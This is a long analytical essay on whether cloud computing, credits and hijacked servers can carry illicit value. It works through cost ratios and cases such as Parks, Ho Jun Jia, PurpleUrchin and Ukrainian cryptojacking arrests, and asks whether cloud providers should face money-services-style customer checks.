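# Cloud and decentralized computing as a channel for illicit value, and whether providers should check their customers as money services businesses do

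## How computing power can carry value, and what anti-money-laundering rules ask

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power, often called compute, over the internet. A customer who needs a thousand processors for an afternoon can rent them by the hour from a company with a data center. Compute is expensive to supply and useful to almost anyone, so people steal it by opening accounts they never intend to pay for or by breaking into other people's servers. Some then mine cryptocurrency with the stolen compute or resell it. Less often, offenders have bought compute with stolen money, hoping to launder the money.

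That last practice is money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money or other property so that its holder can use it. The United Nations Development Programme's *Anti Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Policy* divides the process into placement, when the proceeds enter the financial system; layering, when transfers and conversions obscure the trail; and reintegration, when the money returns as apparently legal wealth. Banks and money transmitters must look for signs of this among their customers, but sellers of computing mostly don't have to. Whether they should depends a good deal on how well computing can carry value, which depends first on how providers sell it.

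### How providers sell compute

The basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. Most customers pay afterwards. Amazon Web Services (AWS) measures what each customer uses, issues an invoice at the end of the month and by default charges the credit card on file. One-time fees, such as an upfront payment to reserve capacity, are due immediately, according to AWS's *Understanding your bill*. Billing in arrears is a form of lending, because the provider may deliver weeks of service before it finds out whether the customer will pay.

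Customers can also pay with cloud credits, which are prepaid or promotional balances that a provider accepts for its own services. New AWS customers receive $100 in promotional credits and can earn more by completing set activities. Start-ups can apply for credits through a separate program, and AWS uses automated tools to collect public information from their websites and evaluate their applications.

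Resellers add a layer between the provider and the user. SoftwareOne's *How will I be invoiced?* describes a typical arrangement, in which the reseller sends the customer a monthly invoice for AWS usage. The company that owns the machines may then know very little about the person running the software, even if it knows the reseller well.

Hash rental is a narrower trade, in which the customer pays to use someone else's machines to mine cryptocurrency to a wallet the customer chooses. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers anti-money-laundering rules, considered one such business in a letter, *Application of Money Services Business regulations to the rental of computer systems* (2014). The company rented out its mining system for 24 hours to 30 days at a time. The customer supplied a few details of its mining account, the company entered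 them into the machine, and the customer owned everything the machine mined. The company had no access to the customer's wallet and never handled the coins, and FinCEN concluded that the rental did not make it a money transmitter. Cloud mining is a similar service.

Decentralized compute markets match renters with independent owners of machines. Renters usually pay in a cryptocurrency token, and the market settles the payment on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

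### Why processor time can become money without a buyer

Unlike most stolen goods, computing power can be turned into money without a buyer, through cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies have no central bookkeeper, so miners compete continuously to add the next batch of transactions to the ledger. A miner's machine combines the batch with a trial number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins; otherwise the machine tries another number. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of all the guesses on the network. The winner receives newly created coins and transaction fees at an address it chooses.

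The income is easy to estimate:

expected income = (miner's computing power ÷ network's computing power) × value of the coins paid out

If a network pays out coins worth $1 million a day, a machine with one millionth of the network's computing power earns about $1 a day on average. But a machine mining alone could go years without earning any coins, so most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and divides the new coins among them.

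A cryptocurrency network pays miners without checking who they are or who owns the machine, so a miner needs no customers or invoices. The payout also does not depend on what the computing cost. An honest miner stops when electricity and rent exceed the value of the coins. Mining on an ordinary cloud server at its published price will usually cost far more than it earns, because competition among miners with cheap power and specialized hardware keeps the payout low. Someone who is not paying for the server can still profit.

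### Theft, conversion and laundering

Computing can play three roles in a crime, and accounts of cloud abuse often confuse them. The differences are easier to see in an invented case involving $100,000 of computing, priced at the provider's published rates.

Suppose an offender opens an account under a false name, uses the $100,000 of computing to render an animated film, and disappears without paying. This is theft of computing in the everyday sense, but it is not money laundering. The offender has a film and no money. The provider has lost between the cost of the electricity and the full $100,000, depending on whether a paying customer would have wanted the same machines. If the offender had instead taken over a real customer's account, the bill would have gone to that customer, at least at first.

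Suppose the offender uses the $100,000 of stolen computing to mine coins worth $5,000. This is conversion, the use of computing to turn stolen access into money. The other $95,000 went on electricity and machine time that the network did not reward. The offender might make more by selling the access, which would bring in $30,000 if buyers paid 30 cents on the dollar. The cost ratio measures this loss as the dollars of computing consumed for each dollar of proceeds the offender obtains. It is 20 for the mining and about 3.3 for the resale. Either way, the proceeds come from a crime, and the offender may still have to launder them.

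Laundering through computing starts with money that is already stolen. An offender holding $100,000 in stolen cryptocurrency might pay it to a hash rental company and receive newly mined coins worth $80,000 in a new wallet. The cost ratio is 1.25, and the $20,000 difference is in effect a fee for breaking the trail. New coins have no previous owners, so an investigator who traces them back along the blockchain reaches a mining reward or a pool's payout and finds no theft there. The link to the theft remains in the original payment to the rental company and in the company's records.

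The ratio gives a rough way to tell the roles apart. A ratio of 20 is tolerable when somebody else pays for the computing, but it makes little sense for a launderer, who would get back only $5,000 of every $100,000 spent. A high ratio therefore suggests theft and conversion, while laundering is plausible only when the ratio is fairly close to one. The ratio also depends on the prices used to calculate it. If large customers pay half the provider's published rate, a ratio of 20 at published prices is 10 at theirs, and the value of mined coins can change considerably between mining and sale.

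Criminal charges are a less reliable guide to whether computing was used to disguise criminal proceeds, because US money laundering statutes also prohibit passing more than $10,000 of such proceeds through a bank with no attempt at disguise. A fraudster who uses stolen cloud computing to mine cryptocurrency, sells it and buys a car can face this charge even though the computing disguised nothing.

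### A poor substitute for money

Money keeps its face value until its holder spends it, and anyone will take it. Compute holds value poorly and is not widely accepted as payment. An hour on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, is gone once the customer has used it. The blogger shuaiyao (2026) points out that nobody can store an hour or carry it over, and that an hour no one rents is also lost.

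Credits last longer than hours of computing time, but providers write their terms to stop credits from circulating. Under AWS's promotional credit terms, each code works once, on one account, and the customer may not sell, rent or transfer the credit. The credit has no cash value, expires, becomes void if sold, and does not cover cryptocurrency mining. AWS also voids credits on accounts opened solely to collect them, and can demand repayment of credit used in breach of the terms. The *Promotional Credit Terms* of DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, contain nearly the same ban on sale and transfer. These terms deter customers who want to keep their accounts. A customer using an invented name has much less to lose, so how well the terms work depends on whether the provider notices breaches.

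Resale is costly for a related reason. Buyers of stolen access pay a fraction of the official price because they know the provider may close the account at any time and they will have nobody to complain to.

Some features of the market weaken these limits. A credit that customers could transfer freely between accounts would work as a small private currency. Tokens weaken the limits further, because the owner of a machine on a decentralized market can rent out an hour that would otherwise be lost and receive an asset that can be stored and traded on exchanges. Mining has the same effect without a renter. In each case, the laundering risk lies mostly at the point where computing is converted into something that holds its value longer.

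Financial firms are also beginning to treat compute as a commodity. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, and the data company Silicon Data announced plans for two futures contracts that track the hourly rental cost of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, each representing a month's rent. The launch was subject to regulatory review, and according to the law firm Willkie (2026), the US derivatives regulator has requested comment on whether compute, as people now buy and sell it, can support such contracts. The contracts would settle in cash, so a holder would have a position on the price of compute but no right to use any. The price index may be more useful than the contracts for detecting laundering, because auditors can compare invoices with it.

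### Gift cards and false invoices

Among everyday products, a cloud credit is most like a gift card. Both are prepaid claims on one seller's products, and both lose value on resale. But anyone who has a gift card's number can usually spend it, which is why thieves and scammers like gift cards, whereas a redeemed cloud credit stays in one account. US regulators already treat some prepaid products as a laundering risk. The federal *Rules for Money Services Businesses*, published online in the eCFR, require companies that provide or sell prepaid access to have procedures to verify the identity of people who obtain it under a prepaid program, and to collect their name, date of birth, address and identification number. Sellers must do the same for anyone who obtains prepaid access to more than $10,000 in a day. The program rules don't cover cards that work only at a particular merchant and hold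 no more than $2,000, so most ordinary gift cards are exempt.

Trade-based money laundering, in which the parties move value by lying about a sale, is a closer match for larger sums. The Singapore Ministry of Law's *Trade-Based Money Laundering* describes the basic method as misstating the price of a good or service, with the importer and exporter colluding. The British government handbook *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering* adds fictitious trading, in which the seller supplies nothing. In its main case study, the suspects acted as both seller and buyer, and produced invoices and purchase orders for goods that did not exist. The handbook notes that such techniques can also work with services.

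Computing would fit the pattern. One company could bill another under the same ownership for $100,000 of processing that never ran, and the dirty money would arrive as revenue, with little lost except tax and bank fees. No machine has to run, so the cost ratio does not apply, and there is no shipment for customs officers to inspect. However, real computing leaves usage logs and power bills, and if the invoice claimed that the work ran on an independent provider's machines, that provider's logs would contradict it.

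It is hard to say how often this happens. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) has sections on casinos, art, luxury goods and prepaid access, but none on cloud computing. This is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because the assessment draws partly on reports that financial institutions file about suspicious customers, and cloud providers have no duty to file them.

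### The duties of financial firms

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international anti-money-laundering standard. It adopted its current Recommendations in 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. Countries implement them in their own ways. In the United States, the main law is the Bank Secrecy Act. A proposed rule from FinCEN (2026) lists the businesses that must run anti-money-laundering programs under the act, including banks, casinos, securities brokers, insurers and money services businesses (MSBs). The legal category of MSB includes money transmitters, which accept money or a substitute for it from one person and pass it to another.

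The owner of an MSB must register it with FinCEN within 180 days of establishing it, and renew every two years, so that the government knows who is in the business. The IRS, the US tax agency, says in its guide for MSBs that virtual currency exchangers generally must register too. An MSB must also keep a written anti-money-laundering program in proportion to its risks, appoint someone to run it, train its staff and arrange independent reviews.

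Customer identification, the core of "know your customer" (KYC), ties an account to a real person. This gives the police someone to look for and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. Identification is part of customer due diligence (CDD), which also covers who owns the customer, what the customer wants the account for, and whether later activity fits that purpose.

Identifying a corporate customer achieves little if it is a shell company, so beneficial ownership rules aim to find the people behind it. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* explains that a covered institution must identify and verify each individual who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, and one individual who controls it. The rule covers banks, mutual funds, and brokers in securities and commodities, but not money services businesses (MSBs).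 Requiring cloud providers to check customers "as money services businesses do" would therefore not by itself make them find out who owns a corporate customer.

The United States has also been loosening its rules on identifying company owners. Since February 2026, FinCEN has no longer required covered institutions to verify a company's owners every time it opens an account. They must do so when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. In August, FinCEN permanently ended the separate duty of US companies to report their owners to the government, and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. Certain foreign companies must still report their foreign owners, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarizes. A bank that asks a US company who owns it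 now has no federal register of domestic owners to check the answer against, and neither would a cloud provider with a similar duty. A further rule on banks' duties was on the way in September, according to Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026).

Monitoring is meant to catch criminals whom an identity check at sign-up cannot, such as a genuine customer who later turns to crime or a thief who takes over a genuine account. Software flags unusual transactions, and human analysts decide which to report. In *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, a review of compliance technology, El Harras and Salahddine (2025) identify false positives as a key challenge and say that replacing fixed rules with machine learning is still more of an aspiration than a reality.

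MSBs pass the results to the authorities in suspicious activity reports. An MSB must generally file one when a transaction involves at least $2,000 and the firm knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is criminal, that the customer is trying to evade the rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts and must keep the report confidential. Closing a bad account protects the firm, but the customer can go elsewhere, and a report lets investigators connect that customer with activity at other firms.

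MSBs must keep suspicious activity reports and supporting documents for five years and record details of larger transfers, which preserves evidence for cases that surface late. In 2020, FinCEN proposed sharply lowering the threshold for recording cross-border transfers and extending the requirement to cryptocurrency, but it withdrew the plan in November 2026, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

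Sanctions screening compares customers with official lists of people, companies and governments with whom business is forbidden. It is meant to deny them services altogether, whether or not their money comes from crime. Unlike the other duties, US sanctions apply to every US company, including cloud providers. A provider that rents servers to a sanctioned customer can therefore already be liable, even though no anti-money-laundering rule requires it to identify that customer.

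## Cloud accounts and free credits obtained by fraud: Parks and PurpleUrchin

Cloud providers that bill after use are exposed to customers who never intend to pay. A clear example is *United States v. Parks*, which federal prosecutors in Brooklyn, New York, made public in April 2024. Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, promoted himself online as a cryptocurrency expert under the name CP3O. Between January and August 2021, he obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Parks later pleaded guilty to fraud, which settled the outline of the case, but some of the finer detail comes from press accounts of the indictment, whose allegations were never tested before a jury.

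Prosecutors called the scheme cryptojacking, a word that more often refers to mining on machines the miner has broken into. Parks instead deceived the providers into giving him access to their machines.

### How Parks got the machines

Parks opened accounts under various names, company affiliations and email addresses. Some of the addresses used the domains of two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC.

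New cloud accounts usually limit how many machines a customer can run and of what kind. Parks got past these limits by deceiving the providers. He told one that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at the same time, which would have explained a sudden need for many machines. Neither the company nor the students existed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. The providers raised his service levels and let him defer his bills. When they asked about odd usage and growing unpaid balances, he deflected their questions.

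Parks mainly wanted GPUs, which could mine some cryptocurrencies far faster than ordinary processors. Prosecutors said in the indictment that he repeatedly asked one provider for expensive GPU instances (rented virtual servers) and launched tens of thousands of them (quoted in Toulas, 2024). He mined Ether, Litecoin and Monero in several mining pools, and used software to track which instances were mining for which pool. In a September 2022 YouTube video, he boasted that he had spent the first ten days of the previous year writing "a really nice crypto script" and had not worked for the rest of the year.

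Prosecutors did not name the providers. They described one as an e-commerce and cloud computing company based in Seattle, which lost $2.5 million, and the other as a technology company based in Redmond, Washington, which lost more than $969,000. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* points out that the likely victims are Amazon and Microsoft, which are based in those cities.

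According to Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, Parks had five accounts at one provider, and twice he was using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for nonpayment and fraud. The provider had detected the fraud, but suspending one account did not stop him from using another. Whether an identity check would have connected the accounts depends on what information it required about the people behind his two companies.

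In round figures, Parks ran up $3.5 million in cloud bills to mine $1 million in coins, a cost ratio of 3.5. Reddick puts the coins at just over $970,000, which raises the ratio to about 3.6. If Parks had paid his bills, he would have lost more than 70 cents of every dollar he spent. He would have lost money even at half the price.

A ratio of 3.6 is nevertheless low for mining on rented servers, and it reflects conditions in 2021, when Ether was valuable and people could mine it profitably on GPUs. Ethereum, the network that issues Ether, stopped using mining in September 2022, so nobody could repeat the scheme with Ether today.

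### The laundering came afterwards

Parks could sell the coins he mined, but mining did little to hide him. Each machine had to send its work to a mining pool, and the pool had to pay the coins into a wallet. An investigator with records from both the cloud provider and the pool might be able to trace the coins from the unpaid cloud account to that wallet.

Prosecutors said that Parks tried to break that trail by moving the funds through several wallets and cryptocurrency exchanges, an online payment provider and bank accounts. He also used a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique blockchain entries that people usually buy as digital art or collectibles. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* places the marketplace in New York. Buying and reselling an NFT can make money look like the proceeds of a sale, although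 the public accounts of the case do not describe the individual trades.

Parks also structured some of the payments, which means arranging them to avoid triggering reports to the government. Some of the money went into CP3O LLC's bank account, and he used it to secure a $75,000 loan. A loan is useful to someone with criminal proceeds because the borrowed money has an innocent source, the lender. He spent other proceeds on a Mercedes-Benz, jewelry, first-class hotel rooms and travel.

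Parks used cloud computing to produce the money and financial firms to disguise it. The banks, and any exchanges that did business in the United States, already had anti-money-laundering duties. The cloud providers had none, but they also never handled the proceeds. They could see unpaid bills and thousands of busy GPUs, but not the NFTs or the loan.

Prosecutors charged Parks with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. The last charge does not require proof that he disguised the money. In December 2024 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. Prosecutors repeated their account of the laundering at the plea and the sentencing, but the conviction they announced was for fraud, so it would be wrong to cite Parks as convicted of laundering money through the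 cloud.

In August 2025 Judge Eric Komitee sentenced Parks to a year and a day in prison, out of a maximum of 20 years. He also ordered Parks to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes, and left the amount of restitution to be settled later. Forfeiture takes away what an offender gained, while restitution repays what the victims lost, and in a case like this the two amounts can differ widely. Parks gained less than $1 million, but the providers lost up to $3.5 million, depending on how one values the computing.

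### Matthew Ho and the borrowed millionaire

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean also known as Matthew Ho, ran a similar scheme three years before Parks, using other people's identities. In an indictment unsealed in October 2019, US prosecutors accused him of consuming more than $5 million of unpaid cloud services between October 2017 and February 2018, and said he was briefly among the largest users of AWS by volume of data, according to the US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. Like Parks, he persuaded the providers to raise his limits and defer his bills.

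The fullest account of Ho's method comes from Singapore, where the courts dealt with the case. The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reports that Ho forged US driving licences in 2017 and offered them on a dark web forum. In return, the forum's owner gave him the names, addresses and card details of 70 people, including Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's American Express account and opened an AWS account in Merrill's name.

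He then charged about $5.2 million of computing to the card on at least 40 occasions. When a bill for $1.8 million went unpaid, he persuaded AWS to keep serving him. He also obtained about $250,000 of services from Google. Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud. The providers later refunded the money and so bore the loss.

Parks had to invent a business that could plausibly need thousands of machines. Ho used the name of Merrill, a wealthy man in the games industry, and a card that worked, which probably made very large bills look less strange. Because Merrill was a real person, a check that only confirmed his existence would have helped Ho.

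Ho's cost ratio depends on whether his proceeds include the coins he didn't sell. He mined about 1,470 Ether and sold 203 of them for around S$350,000. The computing was worth S$7.5 million, so he consumed about S$21 of it for every S$1 he received. If the unsold coins are valued at the same price, the whole haul was worth about S$2.5 million and the ratio falls to 3. That is close to the figure for Parks, who also mined Ether when its price was high. The lower ratio is better for comparing schemes, because the higher one mostly reflects Ho's decision to keep most of his coins.

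The Register's *US charges Singapore coin miner with conning cloud firms out of compute* (2019) lists the 14 counts in the US indictment: eight of wire fraud, four of access device fraud (the misuse of card and account details), and two of aggravated identity theft. None was for money laundering, although prosecutors said that Ho had exchanged some of the coins for ordinary money. In Singapore he pleaded guilty to 12 charges, including cheating and unauthorized access to computer material. District Judge Brenda Tan sentenced him to ten years in June 2022, noting that he had repaid his victims nothing. His sentence was much longer than Parks's, but it also covered identity theft and drug offences.

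### PurpleUrchin and the free trial

PurpleUrchin, an operation that the security company Sysdig uncovered in 2022, used software to collect free allowances in bulk, each nearly worthless on its own. This took almost no human contact, whereas Parks and Ho each needed somebody at a provider to believe them.

Most of PurpleUrchin's targets were services for programmers. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, can also run that code on its own machines after each change to check that it still works. At the time, GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes of this a month, or about 33 hours. Heroku, which hosts web applications, and Buddy, which builds and tests software, also had free allowances. People can use these allowances to mine cryptocurrency instead, a practice security researchers call freejacking.

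*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) reports that Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy. The operators had automated nearly all of the work. One program opened accounts and handled the confirmation emails, another started the mining, and a dashboard showed how much each wallet had earned.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's own data and counted over 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. It published these findings in January 2023 in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. At the peak, in November 2022, the operation's software was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Unit 42 attributed the operation to a group based in South Africa and traced its activity back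 to August 2019. Sysdig's smaller count doesn't conflict with Unit 42's, because it came from an earlier and narrower view of the same operation. Unit 42 warned that its own chart of GitHub accounts was incomplete.

Besides using free allowances, the operators ran up bills they didn't pay. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances, and concluded with high confidence that the group had opened some of them with false profiles and card details. It called this tactic "Play and Run". One of the largest balances it saw was only $190, though it suspected there were bigger ones elsewhere. Parks committed the same kind of fraud, but for much larger amounts per account.

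Unit 42 also found more than 40 wallets, and software that automatically traded the mined coins on several cryptocurrency exchanges. The trading shows that the operators, like Parks, had to go through exchanges to turn their coins into something more useful. It is not in itself evidence of laundering, since any miner gets paid by selling mined coins.

### What a ratio of 750 measures

Morin estimated that PurpleUrchin would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137. A paying customer would have spent about $103,000 on the same computing, using GitHub's cheapest suitable machines. The cost ratio is therefore about 750, roughly 200 times Parks's. Morin estimated that each account cost GitHub $15 a month, so by her figures an account earned its operator about two cents a month.

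This is an estimate of what mining on such accounts would yield, and nobody has published the operation's actual income. The estimate also uses GitHub's prices to paying customers, which cover a managed service as well as a processor, so the same work on a plain rented server would give a lower ratio. It is still clear enough that the computing cost more than the coins were worth, because the free machines had two processor cores and no GPU, and PurpleUrchin used them to mine obscure coins, such as Tidecoin, that were worth very little.

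The estimate makes the motive hard to explain. If each of the 130,000 accounts had used one month's allowance and earned two cents, the operators would have made $2,600, a poor return on several years of fairly sophisticated programming. Perhaps many accounts lasted longer than a month, the coins were worth more in earlier years, or the unpaid accounts brought in most of the money. Morin suggested that the operators might also have been practising before moving on to more valuable coins, using the mining as a decoy, or preparing to seize control of a small cryptocurrency, which a miner can do with more than half of the network's computing power. She still thought money the most probable motive, and neither company's report contains evidence that such a takeover took place.

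The loss to the providers is equally uncertain. GitHub did not receive a bill for $103,000, and providers treat free trials as a marketing expense. Morin wrote that freejacking on this scale might not cost a provider much. She worried about its growth because the operator has no reason to be efficient with computing that somebody else pays for, and because providers may pass the expense on to honest customers or their service may slow down.

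### What providers changed

Providers had begun to tighten free trials before PurpleUrchin became known. According to Morin, earlier abuse had led many of the companies that build and test software to add steps to opening an account. Some slowed the process with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, and others asked for a valid credit card.

PurpleUrchin's software got through the CAPTCHAs. Requiring a card can change the fraud without ending it. An account without a card can use only its free allowance, but one with a card can usually exceed the allowance and pay later. If the card is false, the provider has extended credit to a person who doesn't exist. This seems to explain the unpaid balances that Unit 42 described.

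AWS's current terms contain some further defences, though they don't mention PurpleUrchin. New customers can choose between a paid plan and a free plan, and AWS puts additional limits on free accounts. One of its smaller credit programs gives each member an initial $250, forbids anyone to register several accounts, and requires members to run up real charges before they receive more credit. The spending requirement may be the most effective of these three defences against people like the PurpleUrchin operators, since it makes every extra account cost money.

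People can also get free computing through third parties. In 2023 Sysdig reported that miners were using Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI models, after enrolling in free courses on the teaching site Coursera that included free access to it (Clark 2023, *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*). In such cases, the course provider's sign-up checks may matter more than Google's, because users sign up with the course provider.

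### Many accounts, small limits

Limits on new accounts are a provider's main protection against customers it knows little about. These limits cap the provider's losses on each account, but a person can get around them by opening many accounts unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

Parks and the PurpleUrchin operators exploited this gap in different ways. Parks got the limits raised on a handful of accounts and opened new ones mainly to replace those a provider had suspended. Parks had five accounts at one of the two providers, which lost an average of at least $190,000 per account, whichever company it was. The PurpleUrchin operators opened many accounts without getting the limits raised. At $15 a month each, nearly 13,000 free GitHub accounts would use as much computing in a month as Parks took with one account on average.

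The second method resembles structuring at a bank, where a customer splits a large sum into deposits that are each too small to report. Banks deal with it by adding up each customer's transactions, which works because they know who the customer is. A cloud provider can't do the same for 100,000 accounts opened under invented names, because it doesn't know that they belong to the same customer.

Sysdig found PurpleUrchin after noticing suspicious behavior in a single software package on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made programs. It then found more than 130 related packages and the accounts that were running them. The accounts were under different names but ran the same software. For a provider, a thousand new customers who all run one unusual program at full power may be a better warning than anything on their sign-up forms.

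In the large frauds, Parks and Ho had to ask for more machines and more time to pay, which PurpleUrchin never did. The provider therefore had to make a decision about both Parks and Ho at some point. A request for thousands of GPUs from a new customer with an unpaid bill is a natural time for the provider to look harder.

### Credits for sale

Promotional credits for start-ups are worth far more than a free trial. An eligible company can receive up to $200,000, according to AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits*. It must be less than ten years old, be at an early stage of raising money, and have a paid-plan AWS account and a website or company profile. A fraudster who obtained the credit by posing as such a company, or a real founder who had no use for it, could sell it.

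AWS's terms forbid selling credit and tie it to one account, so sellers get around them by selling the whole account. In 2026, one anonymous web shop advertised accounts holding $1,000 of AWS credit for $250, $10,000 for $2,499 and $25,000 for $4,999, or 20 to 25 cents per dollar of credit. The shop accepted cryptocurrency and provided support through Telegram.

These advertisements prove that somebody was offering credit, but not that anybody received it. The shop displayed a count of 182 orders and some enthusiastic reviews, but it could have written both itself. Its promises also give reason for doubt. It said the credit would work on every AWS service without restriction, which is untrue under AWS's terms. It described the $25,000 credit as typically valid for twelve months, but guaranteed a replacement for only seven days.

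It is also unclear where the accounts would come from. They could belong to real start-ups selling surplus credit in breach of their contract, or to fake ones that had defrauded AWS. They could be stolen, in which case the original owner might take them back. Or the seller might have no accounts and be defrauding the customers. AWS's right to demand repayment is little use against a seller who already has the buyer's cryptocurrency and whose name AWS doesn't know.

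The seller would convert free credit into cryptocurrency without mining, at a cost ratio of 4 or 5. That ratio is close to the one Parks achieved, and it does not depend on the price of Ether.

The returns are much less attractive for a buyer with stolen cryptocurrency to launder. Suppose the buyer paid $2,499 for $10,000 of credit and used it to mine. At Parks's ratio, the new coins would be worth about $2,800, slightly more than the credit cost. But Parks was mining Ether on GPUs in 2021, and AWS credit does not cover mining. At Morin's ratio for free accounts, the same $10,000 of computing would produce coins worth $13.

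## Hijacked servers turned into cryptocurrency

In January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv and accused him of mining about $2 million in cryptocurrency on roughly a million virtual servers, which he had allegedly created through other people's cloud accounts. Parks and Ho had to persuade providers to trust them, whereas cryptojacking, in the usual sense of the word, means taking over an account or machine whose owner is already trusted.

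### The arrest in Mykolaiv

Police said the suspect began in 2021 and broke into 1,500 accounts with password-guessing software he had written, The Record reports in *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*. The accounts were at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies. Police did not name the provider but called it a well-known American firm, a description that would fit AWS.

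SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* reports that, according to police, the suspect "created" the million virtual servers after hacking the accounts, so he did not break into a million separate machines. A virtual server is a share of a physical computer. A customer can start or delete one in minutes, so far fewer than a million may have been running at any one time during the two years. On average, each account would have launched about 670 servers, and each server would have earned about $2.

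The $2 million figure is also approximate. Europol (2024), the European Union's police agency, put the total at over $2 million, while OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) put it at nearly $2 million. The difference hardly matters, since the coins' value depends on the date used to price them. It matters more that Europol gave no total for the victims' costs, saying only that the account holders were left with huge bills.

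The provider found the compromised accounts on its own but needed the police to find the person using them. In January 2023 it took its information to Europol, which passed it to the Ukrainian authorities, who opened an investigation. Police arrested the suspect on January 9, 2024. They searched three properties and seized computers, bank cards and SIM cards.

The suspect faced charges under part 5 of Article 361 of Ukraine's Criminal Code, which covers unauthorized interference with computer systems and networks, according to SoS-VO's *Hacker Spins up 1 million Virtual Servers to Illegally Mine Crypto*. Police were also looking for accomplices and checking whether he had links to a pro-Russian hacking group. Judicial secrecy in Ukraine protects the suspect's name, according to Vumetric's *Secret multimillion-dollar cryptojacker snared by Ukrainian police* (2024), so a verdict would be hard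 to recognize. None appears to be public, and the accusations should therefore be treated as untested.

Ukrainian police announced a similar arrest in June 2025. They accused a 35-year-old man from Poltava of breaking into more than 5,000 customer accounts at an international hosting company and using them to run virtual machines that mined cryptocurrency. Police said he had carried out cyberattacks since at least 2018 and often moved house to avoid detection, according to Antoniuk's *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency*. They estimated the company's loss at $4.5 million, an average of up to $900 per account.

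Neither case yields a cost ratio, because the authorities published only the suspect's gains in the first and only the victims' losses in the second.

### The university supercomputers

A US grand jury indicted two men in April 2022 over alleged cryptocurrency mining on university supercomputers, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*. Canada extradited one of them, Ryan James Roach, a 35-year-old from Saskatoon, on October 28, 2026. He became the first defendant in the case to appear in an American court when he went before a federal court in Rochester, New York, in November. His alleged accomplice, 41-year-old Mathiew James Stubbings of Ontario, is still contesting or awaiting extradition.

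Prosecutors allege that between June 2016 and December 2019 the two men broke into computers at institutions in New York, Tennessee, North Carolina and Massachusetts. They allegedly looked for universities with supercomputers, researched weaknesses in their networks, stole login details, and installed mining software and rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. *A Saskatoon man is being held in a U.S. jail awaiting trial* (MacLean, 2026) reports that the coin was Electroneum, an obscure cryptocurrency.

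In *Canadian extradited to US for allegedly hacking schools*, Greig (2026) reports charges of conspiracy, obtaining information from a protected computer, and intentional damage to a protected computer. Each man faces up to ten years in prison. The published accounts mention no money laundering charge against either man.

Roach denies taking part. He told the Canadian court that he had worked with Stubbings on unrelated business, that Stubbings had access to the servers involved, and that he himself learned of the hacking only after it had begun. US investigators have his Google searches about weaknesses in the target computers. Roach says he was trying to find out what Stubbings was doing, and that the timing supports him because he began researching one institution's computers only during the attack. Justice Grant Currie, who approved the extradition, wrote that Stubbings appeared to be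 the principal actor. Stubbings has not been tried either.

At the peak, the men allegedly had ten computers running mining software, compared with the million virtual servers in the Ukrainian case. But a supercomputer does the work of many ordinary machines, and prosecutors say the mining took up much of the capacity of at least one. Repairs to a single supercomputer cost an estimated $300,000 or more, according to Currie's decision. Officials have not disclosed how much the men allegedly mined.

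The $300,000 loss differs in kind from a cloud bill. Universities usually run supercomputers for their own researchers, so a hijacked machine produces no invoice. The university loses research time and has to pay people to clean the system. A cost ratio based on the rental price of the computing would leave out the cleanup, which may have been the larger expense.

Prosecutors say that the men also rented virtual private servers in Europe and the United States under false names, and attacked the universities from these servers and from computers they had already hacked. The rented servers helped to hide the attackers, which is different from hiding where money came from.

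### Fifty-three dollars for one

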